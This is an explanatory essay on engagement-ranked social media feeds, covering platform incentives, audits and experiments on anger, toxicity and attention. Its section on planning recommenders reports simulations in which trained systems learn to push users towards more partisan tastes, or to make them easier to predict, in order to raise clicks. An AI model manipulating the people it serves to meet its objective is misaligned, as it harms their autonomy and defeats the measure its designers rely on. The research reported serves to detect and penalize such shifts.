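If the parties' accounts are accurate, they describe reverse adaptation by outsiders. A party normally uses Facebook to win support for its programme. Adopting a harsher tone to reach the same voters is a change of tactics, but a party that changes its policies because other policies spread better on Facebook has let the means determine the end, which is what Winner meant by reverse adaptation. BuzzFeed is a less clear example, because it built its business on viral material from the start.

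None of these outsiders had any say over the weights, and competition made it hard for any of them to hold back. A party that stayed civil while its rivals attacked would lose reach to them, so parties could end up attacking each other even if they all preferred a calmer contest. The Skolt families who bought snowmobiles late were in much the same position.

Some parties didn't need to adapt. The head of social media for Confederation, a far-right Polish party, called the system a "hate algorithm" but said that his party was good with emotional messages. The party formed in late 2018 and won 7 per cent of the vote a year later, and he gave Facebook about 70 per cent of the credit. His estimate is an unverifiable boast, but it illustrates how a ranking change could increase the audience of parties whose style already suited the formula, even if no party changed its behaviour.

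Facebook later reduced several of the weights.

### Short videos from strangers

The 2018 change depended on friends posting things worth discussing, and friends had been posting less of that for years. TikTok, a short-video service, did not depend on friends' posts. Its "For You" feed selects videos from across the service, and TikTok (2023) says that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier successes directly affect the ranking. New users can choose topics such as pets or travel, or start with generally popular videos, and the system adjusts as they respond.

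TikTok's main measure is also how people watch. The company describes finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. According to The Verge Today (2021), a leaked internal document set out a simplified score that combined likes, comments, watch time and whether the user played the video. Short videos suit this method because someone who watches thirty of them in 15 minutes gives the system thirty responses, instead of the one it would get from a single long video.

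TikTok acknowledges that such a system can produce an increasingly uniform stream of videos, and that "engagement bias" can affect any recommender. The company mixes in unfamiliar material to counteract this. In an audit, *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that users have trouble correcting the feed themselves. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but the option was hard to find, and once accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic often dominated their feeds again.

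Rivals copied the format, Instagram with Reels and YouTube with Shorts. In July 2022 Instagram also began to put recommended posts from accounts that users didn't follow into their main feeds. The change drew a strong backlash, and the celebrity Kylie Jenner shared a petition to "Make Instagram Instagram again" (Fortune, 2023). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept recommending these posts and competing to supply video, although Zuckerberg had warned against passively watching video four years earlier.

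### Why the business favours engagement

Advertising accounted for nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020. Revenue from a feed is roughly the number of daily users multiplied by the minutes each one spends on it, the advertisements shown per minute and the average price of an advertisement. If the other factors stay the same, 10 per cent more minutes raise revenue by 10 per cent. Meta has warned investors for years that its revenue could suffer if users become less engaged.

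The same formula explains why a company might accept a fall in minutes, as Facebook did in 2018. If each person spends 5 per cent less time on the app, total time doesn't fall as long as slightly over 5 per cent more people come each day. Cameron and colleagues are sceptical of Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that increasing time spent was never the goal, but the 2018 decision gives it some support. The company mainly needed people to keep returning. Zuckerberg has also argued that promoting anger for profit would make no sense, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Their reluctance is a reason to keep advertisements away from angry posts, but those posts can still bring people back to the app, where they see advertisements beside other posts.

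Engagement can also be measured quickly. Facebook was testing ranking changes on 1 per cent of users by 2013, according to The Next Web (2013), and such a test produces millions of clicks and comments within days. Surveys are slower and reach fewer people, so a team that has to decide this month whether to release a change will tend to rely on engagement data.

Competition makes it costly for a platform to give up users' time voluntarily. In 2012, YouTube justified its pursuit of watch time by comparing the 4 billion hours people spent watching it each month with the several hours a day that households spent watching television. Instagram likewise competes with TikTok for users' evenings. In February 2022, when Facebook reported its first fall in active users, its parent company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

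### What the platforms say they optimize in 2026

YouTube has moved furthest from engagement in its public statements. It gives its algorithm the goals of helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. YouTube still uses watch time, but it describes surveys as a way to understand satisfaction, "not just watch time".

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that the software orders posts by what a user will find most valuable and relevant, but also that the models help select content "you're most likely to engage with". Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated the same month, lists ten significant predictions. Seven are about whether someone will start, finish or keep watching reels, one is about likes, and two are about requests to hide a reel or see fewer like it. None of the ten predicts a survey answer, but the list is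 incomplete, and Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) said that some of its predictions draw on surveys.

In an explanation from 2023 that was still on its site in June 2026, TikTok says it ranks videos by how likely they are to interest the user, and infers interest mostly from behaviour. TikTok, Meta and YouTube, unlike X, don't publish their ranking weights, so outsiders can't tell how much watch time a poor survey rating would outweigh.

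## Do engagement-ranked feeds give people what they want?

Companies that rank by engagement treat behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption, and it works well enough for many choices. Someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it. But people may click on things in a feed that they would rather not have seen. The feed may also gradually change what they want, in which case their clicks reflect preferences it helped create. Researchers have fairly good evidence of a gap between what people click on and what they want. The evidence that feeds change what people want is much weaker, although that idea has caused more alarm.

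### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In the paper's model, a platform is in the same position as the host, because the company running it wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

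Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The deliberating self gets a say only when an item fails to hook the impulsive one. It then decides whether to leave, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its judgment as what the user actually wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

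- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberating self.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberating self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the model calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the deliberating self is interested, for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then it has had enough, but the user stays for as long as one item after another hooks the impulsive self. That lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

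expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the deliberating self never opens the app. The table shows an example with the invented values *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
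| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

The platform has data only for the middle column, so its service would seem to be improving steadily until the user abruptly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that varies, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. Suppose the platform finds better material, with no moreishness, that keeps the deliberating self interested for six items instead of five. Sessions again lengthen to six items, but the benefit rises to 3. An A/B test that recorded only session length would give the same result for this change as for the one that cut the benefit to 1.5.

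The two qualities often go together, since a funny video is both hard to stop watching and worth watching. If *v* in the example rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*, the benefit climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, and it reaches zero when sessions are almost 11 items long. A company could therefore find engagement an excellent guide in its early years and keep following it long after further increases in engagement had begun to reduce the benefit.

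This model is useful because it doesn't assume a greedy company. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed would face the same problem, because the plug-in would have the same data. The model therefore helps show how harm could come about without anyone choosing it. But it doesn't measure how moreish real feeds are. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what they will get from a visit and open the app only after deliberating. If so, return visits are a better measure of what people want than minutes, and Facebook's 2018 decision to accept fewer minutes in exchange for more daily visitors made some sense. But if people open apps out of habit, return visits have the same flaw as minutes.

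### What Twitter's ranking selected

Finding the gap on a real service requires asking people about particular posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown them, and the researchers also fetched the first ten tweets from each person's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions and their own, whether political tweets expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

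The study reports differences in units of standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of a measure, so that results on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
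| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Most of the political tweets in both the chronological and the ranked feed expressed anger, but ranking raised the share from 52 to 62 per cent. It also raised the share expressing hostility towards the other side from 38 to 46 per cent.

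Twitter's A/B tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the service. But when Milli and colleagues asked users to rate tweets, the users rated ranked tweets only slightly higher than unranked ones overall, and rated ranked political tweets lower. This is roughly what the two-selves model predicts when a feed becomes harder to stop reading without becoming much better.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test for whatever brings people back and the researchers assumed that pleasant feelings would do that. Instead, readers reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Strong feelings of any kind seem to have been enough to bring people back.

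These findings have several limitations. The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and 56 per cent of them were Democrats. They reported immediate reactions to single tweets, and a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that measured attitudes over a longer period found no significant effect on how people felt about the other side. Survey answers are also a proxy for what people want, and some people may say they don't want political quarrels because that is the respectable answer. On the other hand, the comparison may understate what ranking does, because ranking also influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts that ranking has shown them, and writers had had years to learn what spreads.

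### What happens if the feed asks people instead

The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of roughly twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and it made readers happier.

But nearly all of the improvement from ranking by stated preference came from removing tweets by the other political side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility aimed at the other side stayed about the same. Twitter's engagement ranking had raised the share of political tweets written by the other side from 11 to 16 per cent, so ranking by stated preference could produce more of an echo chamber than ranking by engagement did.

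Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when a person wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. It seems a promising compromise, but somebody has to decide that hostility counts against a post, which goes beyond giving people what they say they want. The pool of twenty tweets was also very small, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

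### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can also remove one kind of post and observe what people do without it. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without notice. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This removed about 7 per cent of what the group would have seen.

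People used the services slightly less. A combined index of engagement fell by only 0.054 SD, but the drop was more noticeable on Facebook, where daily time fell by 1.3 minutes, or 9 per cent, and people saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A company that made this change to its feed would therefore lose some business to competitors that hadn't.

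The toxicity of what people in the treated group wrote also fell, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. If this result holds generally, hostile posts do harm beyond their direct effect on readers, because they lead some readers to write hostile posts themselves.

A fall in engagement doesn't show whether people were better or worse off, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts. There were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no difference to the amount, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than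 a cleaner version. So people may click on hateful posts without benefiting from them, but this may not be true of posts that are merely vulgar. In the 2025 draft, the researchers concluded that engagement and welfare need not align. Their abstract, as revised in May 2026, keeps the findings about engagement but no longer includes that claim.

A newer experiment makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. It found that hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not alone explain the result.

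Loneliness seems to be the main reason. It rose by 0.34 SD in the treated group. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than friends. Most of the hidden political posts whose affiliation could be identified came from the user's own side, which fits the finding that people don't much mind hostility when it is aimed at their opponents.

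This is one working paper with a modest sample, and the average change was less than a point on a 21-point anxiety scale. But if the result holds up, toxic posts were giving people a sense of company that a survey about individual posts would probably miss. The comparison with potato chips would then be too simple, because it leaves out that sense of company.

Other evidence suggests that hiding such posts may not change behaviour at all. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The trials found no change in participation, visits or how much offensive material people wrote themselves. Neighbours may behave differently from strangers on X, but trials of this size are a good reason not to rely much on a fall of 0.054 SD among 742 volunteers.

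### Does the feed change what people want?

All of this takes people's wants as given. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, in his book *Human Compatible* and his Reith Lectures for the BBC, that software designed to maximize clicks changes those wants. He says designers expected it to show people more of what they already liked. According to the New Statesman's account of the lectures, he argues that it instead learned to alter its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to make the user more predictable. It is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on, and people with extreme preferences seem to be more predictable.

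When a ranking system changes what its users want, researchers call the change an induced preference shift. Such a shift would be a form of Winner's reverse adaptation, except that the software would cause much of the users' adaptation.

Russell's claim requires that the choice of posts can change people's tastes, that the change produces more clicks, and that the system can learn this and act on it. Each of these could be false. A new habit alone doesn't prove that a person's tastes have changed. Someone who discovers a woodworking channel and then watches it every day may have wanted one all along without knowing it existed.

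The systems of the 2010s may also have been unable to detect any gain from slowly changing a person's tastes. Matching present tastes brings a large and immediate gain in clicks, while the gain from changing them would be small, arrive much later and be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Predicting the next click, or planning ahead

Whether a system has an incentive to change its users depends on how engineers train it. The ranking system that X published estimates how a user will respond to each post now. Researchers call a system like this myopic, because it gets no credit for anything that happens later. With reinforcement learning, engineers can instead reward the software for the total engagement it collects over a long period, so it can learn to make recommendations that get fewer clicks today but lead to more next month. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind.

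Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show why the difference matters. Their simulated system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user is strongly left-wing and starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation includes a backlash effect, based on studies of real social media users. Each article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

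A myopic system would recommend the left-wing source every time and get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles (a number invented for this example) were enough to raise this user's left-wing click probability to the maximum. A system that planned ahead could show those eight first, for 0.8 expected clicks, and then 22 left-wing articles, for another 16.5. It would get about 17 clicks in total, and the user would have become more extreme.

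The system in the simulation learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, but which made them more partisan and so increased their engagement later. It also manipulated the right-wing users, but not the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Their test for it is whether the system makes any recommendation that it wouldn't have made if recommendations had no effect on the user's later tastes.

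Making the system myopic may not solve the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on its predictions can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The incentive to change users can exist without affecting the system's behavior, because its training gives it no way to detect the incentive. They call such an incentive hidden and ask what could reveal it.

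In one of their tests, a program repeatedly guessed two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But the researchers set up the test so that a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training produced a program that guessed zero, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop of training, in which they ran many copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often learned to guess high to make the next round easier, even though the measure of success hadn't changed. In a simulated news feed, the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

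As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between groups of users so that no program could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated feed.

A/B testing closely resembles that outer loop. If one version of the ranking nudged its users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, its figures would be better and the team would keep it. A company could therefore select for changes in its users even if its ranking system were purely myopic. This is only an analogy, and most A/B tests are probably too short for tastes to change much. But the possibility means that inspecting the ranking code, as outsiders can now do with X's, wouldn't settle the question.

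*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of system directly. In its simulation, the long-run optimizer drove everyone's preferences towards the same spot, and the myopic system did so to a lesser degree.

To judge such changes they needed a baseline, since people's tastes change anyway. They used the tastes that a person would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items. The measure then compares how much the person values what the system shows them with how much that other version of the person would have valued it:

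shift = sum over time of (value of the item to the person as they are − value of the item to the person they would have been)

Suppose a woman now values political quarrels at 0.9, but would have valued them at 0.2 after a year of random posts. Every quarrel in her feed adds the difference, 0.7, to the total. Ordinary engagement figures would include only the 0.9, which would count as a success. On this measure, the long-run optimizer scored 35 per cent worse than the myopic system, which scored 40 per cent worse than a system penalized for changing its users.

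A random feed is an odd stand-in for natural life, and the measure would also penalize a system that had taught someone to love opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag harmless changes. The larger limitation of all three papers is that the researchers built their simulated users so that recommendations could change them. The results show that an optimizer can exploit this susceptibility where it exists, and that long-run training makes this more likely. They don't show how susceptible real people are, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

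### The evidence from YouTube

YouTube became the test case for a popular version of the same idea, that recommendations lead ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Many researchers investigated this with automated accounts that watch a set list of videos and then record what the site recommends. In a large audit of this kind, Haroon and colleagues (2023) found that problematic channels became more common further along the trail of recommendations, especially for accounts trained on far-right videos, but remained a small share of the total.

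Audits that use automated accounts can establish what YouTube offers, but not what viewers would have watched without its recommendations. An automated account will follow a trail that a person might abandon after one video. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, describes a way around this. Four bots first watch the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube has the same viewing history for each. One bot then continues to copy the user's choices, while the other three follow a simple rule, such as always playing the top sidebar recommendation or picking a random video from the homepage.

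On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the human. The opposite would be expected if recommendations were pulling people towards extremes. The difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos, who chose more partisan videos than the recommendations would have led them to. This agrees with other research, summarized by Milli and colleagues, which found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and through links on other sites.

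This is strong evidence against the rabbit hole as a description of YouTube in recent years, but weaker evidence against Russell's argument. The study began after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so it can't rule out that earlier versions were worse. The bots were also given the viewing histories of people who might have used YouTube for a decade. If recommendations had helped form those people's tastes years before, the method would count the resulting viewing as their own choice.

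Experiments that control what people see avoid the second problem, but they cover only short periods. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants balanced or slanted recommendations on a site that looked like YouTube, and found little effect on their political opinions after one sitting. Russell's claim is about years of small adjustments, and no experiment has come close to testing that.

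### Hostility without a ranking system

The rival explanation is that people bring their tastes with them. An experiment on a TikTok-like service in India offers some support for this. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports the experiment, which replaced personalized ranking with randomly chosen posts for some users.

Those users shared fewer toxic posts, but mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. They also became less willing to share toxic posts, which accounted for a smaller part of the change. If the ranking had created their taste for such posts, that willingness would probably have fallen further, though perhaps not quickly.

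Networks may also reward hostility even when software does little to promote it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform on which language models played the users. The users could post, repost and follow one another, but the platform had none of the elaborate prediction used in commercial feeds. The network still divided into partisan camps, a small elite received most of the attention, and more extreme voices got more attention than moderate ones. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that people repost what provokes them, and that these reposts bring the original posters new followers. Changing to a chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme voices a greater advantage.

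How much weight this deserves depends on whether language models behave like people. Their training text includes a great deal of social media from platforms that rank by engagement, so they may reproduce habits that ranking encouraged. They may also match partisan stereotypes more closely than real partisans do. A separate simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), used 13,835 artificial users to test ways to increase engagement with verified news. For one method, it compared the results with a study of real people, and the effects went in the same direction. This offers some reassurance, but it concerned news rather than hostility. The simulation found that moving news to the top of the feed worked better than adding more news or having celebrities endorse it, so the order of posts still mattered a good deal.

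Many of the problems people blame on either users or software probably come from both together, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues. The Twitter audit gives a rough idea of each one's share, at least for anger. More than half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were already angry, and ranking added ten percentage points. A case for drift can count those ten points, plus any effect ranking had already had on the people writing the tweets, which nobody has measured.

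## What have engagement-ranked feeds done to attention?

More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day. People who say that feeds have damaged attention may mean that users spend more time on them than they want to, that this time displaces other activities, or that feeds weaken the ability to concentrate. The evidence is strongest for unwanted time. There is some good evidence on displacement, while most research on concentration is correlational.

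Much of this research doesn't test ranking itself. Some researchers varied the ranking, some varied how much people used particular apps, and others blocked internet access on the whole phone. Only an experiment that changes the ranking and nothing else can isolate its effect, and few researchers outside social media companies have run one.

### Time people would rather not spend

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran the most informative experiment on unwanted use, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment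 varied people's use of six apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (counted as one app).

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

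To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random selection of participants set daily time limits for each app. When someone reached a limit the app closed, and unlike with the tools built into phones, most people couldn't override this immediately. Although participants earned nothing by setting limits, 78 per cent set ones that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the feature for three weeks, which people content with how much they use an app would have little reason to do.

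The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but self-control problems also add to use indirectly, because too much use today strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues included this effect in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. The 22 minutes is more certain, since the rest depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. An ordinary time-limit feature may reduce use by less than 22 minutes, because the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal. But the 31 per cent estimate rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble the American population.

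The average hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The brief also notes that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020, so the figures may be out of date.

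This evidence doesn't show how much of the unwanted time is due to ranking. A web browser has no ranked feed of its own, and people could presumably also spend too long on a chronological feed.

Two experiments varied only the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election campaign. This substantially reduced their time and activity on the platforms over the three-month study. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched ranking on for some X users and off for others. Nature Asia reports that users assigned to the ranked feed engaged more with the platform. Together with Twitter's own A/B tests, these experiments are solid evidence that ranking increases use.

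People may leave a chronological feed sooner because it is duller, so the extra time they spend on an engagement-ranked feed isn't evidence that the additional use is unwanted. In the two-selves model, sessions can lengthen because the material is better or because it is harder to stop. Allcott and colleagues call in their brief for more research on how to tell apart the features that produce these two effects.

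Researchers could test whether ranking causes unwanted use by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed and then offering everyone time limits. If people with the ranked feed set stricter limits, or paid more for them, ranking would be responsible for some of the unwanted time. Nobody seems to have tried this. The closest evidence is a Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which users rated ranked tweets only slightly higher than chronological ones. This suggests that users don't value the additional time much, but the audit didn't measure that value directly.

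### Where the freed time goes

Time spent on a feed displaces other activities, and how much that matters depends on what people would otherwise have done. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen users money to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram, and used a phone app to track what they did instead. The table converts the study's percentages into minutes for each hour people gave up.

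| Where the hour went | Hour taken from Facebook | Hour taken from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 23 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Snapchat, or the other of Meta's two platforms | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All other apps | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |

Most of the freed time therefore stayed on the phone. Games took up more of the time freed from Facebook than any other type of app, and YouTube took up the largest share of the time freed from Instagram. The offline figures may also overstate time away from screens, since a phone app would presumably count watching television as offline time.

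The researchers had worked for Meta in an antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, though they state that Meta did not fund the paper. The regulator argued that Facebook and Instagram compete mainly with Snapchat, while Meta said they compete with everything else people do with their time, online or offline. These results support Meta's position. Goodman and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Guy Aridor, in which 366 students lost access to YouTube or Instagram for a week. Its estimates are imprecise, but they too show considerable switching to offline activities and to Facebook.

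Phone use may cut into sleep. Participants in the digital addiction experiment were less likely to report losing sleep to their phones if they were paid to cut their use or had access to the time limits.

All these experiments varied app use rather than ranking, so they don't show which activities ranking itself displaces. But they suggest that a single company would have trouble giving people their time back. If Instagram abandoned ranking and its users closed the app sooner, many of them would probably open YouTube, which also has a ranked feed. This is closer to drift than to control, because no company controls the total time people spend on feeds.

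### The ability to concentrate

The largest body of research on concentration compares heavy and light viewers of short videos. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 71 such studies. According to a summary by the health website FoundMyFitness, the studies covered 98,299 people, and heavier use was moderately associated with poorer cognition. The association was clearest for attention and impulse control and weaker for memory, and there was no reliable association with reasoning.

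The part of the analysis that covers cognition is much smaller than readers might assume from the headline numbers. It rests on 14 Chinese studies, according to a 2025 critique in the libertarian magazine Reason. Nguyen and colleagues caution, as the medical site esanum reports, that many of the studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measured viewing and cognition at the same time. Such studies can't show whether short videos weaken attention, whether people who already have trouble concentrating prefer them, or both.

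*Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, has the same difficulty. It collected 42 studies of people aged 25 or younger and found that heavy use went with more inattention and impulsivity. But 88 per cent of the studies were cross-sectional, and all relied on people's own accounts of their viewing rather than logged data. Definitions of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. The reviewers rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and of the other 30 as very low.

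One of these studies recorded the brain activity of 29 Austrian university students as they picked out rare shapes from common ones. Those who said they watched short videos for more than four hours a day had a weaker brain response to the rare shapes, which usually means a person is paying less attention to them. Only 14 students were in this group, and they may have differed from the others before they started watching short videos.

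Ebster and colleagues describe short-video apps as combining personalized selection, endless scrolling and rapid changes of subject. None of the studies comparing heavy with light viewers can separate the effects of these features, because heavy viewers get more of all three.

Experiments avoid the problem of which came first. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, a laboratory study, participants watched either short videos, a documentary or nothing. They then alternated between tasks, with a cue showing which was next. People normally switch more smoothly when they have longer to prepare after the cue. The extra time helped those who had watched a documentary or nothing, but not those who had watched short videos. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* describes its evidence as preliminary and reports a temporary impairment of one kind of preparation. The experiment varied what people watched rather than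 how software ranked it, so the rapid changes of subject alone could explain the result.

The strongest evidence that people's attention can improve comes from a randomized trial, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to block all mobile internet on their iPhones for two weeks, with one group starting later as a comparison. Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 afterwards. Participants did better on a computer test of sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to ten years of age-related decline, or to about a quarter of the difference between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

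The result is less definite than these comparisons suggest. Only 57 per cent of participants installed the blocking app and only a quarter went the full two weeks offline, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Pamela Ferdinand, in an article on the trial, adds that those who kept the block for at least ten days started with better attention and mental health than the others. Participants also knew the study was about smartphones, so some may have tried harder on the second test.

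The paper reports that symptoms of depression fell in the trial by more than the average effect of antidepressants, but this comparison also calls for caution. Antidepressant trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, which removes the effect of expecting to feel better, and there is no placebo for losing internet access. In the digital addiction experiment, participants paid to cut their use also reported better concentration and less distraction, but the changes in depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

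The trial varied use of the whole phone, including email, news, maps and games, so it provides very little evidence about ranked feeds in particular. It is also unclear whether two weeks without mobile internet restored an ability that phones had weakened or just removed a source of interruption. Either way, the improvement is mildly reassuring, because damage that mostly goes away within two weeks can't be very deep.

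### What people would demand to leave

Users also get a great deal from these services. From their payment experiment, Goodman and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, is about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram. The Facebook figure comes to $1,241 a year, close to the $1,300 that an earlier experiment by Allcott and other colleagues found for the median user. The main drawback for users is having to see advertisements, which Goodman and colleagues estimate is equivalent to losing only $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram.

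People can overuse a service and still be much better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average participant $4.62 over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. This is a small fraction of what Goodman and colleagues think Facebook is worth to its users, though the two studies sampled different people and covered different apps.

These estimates are based on the assumption that people's choices are a guide to their interests, which may not hold under the two-selves model. They also measure the value of the whole service, including groups, events and contact with friends. Someone who would want $1,200 to give up Facebook for a year might accept far less to give up only its ranking.

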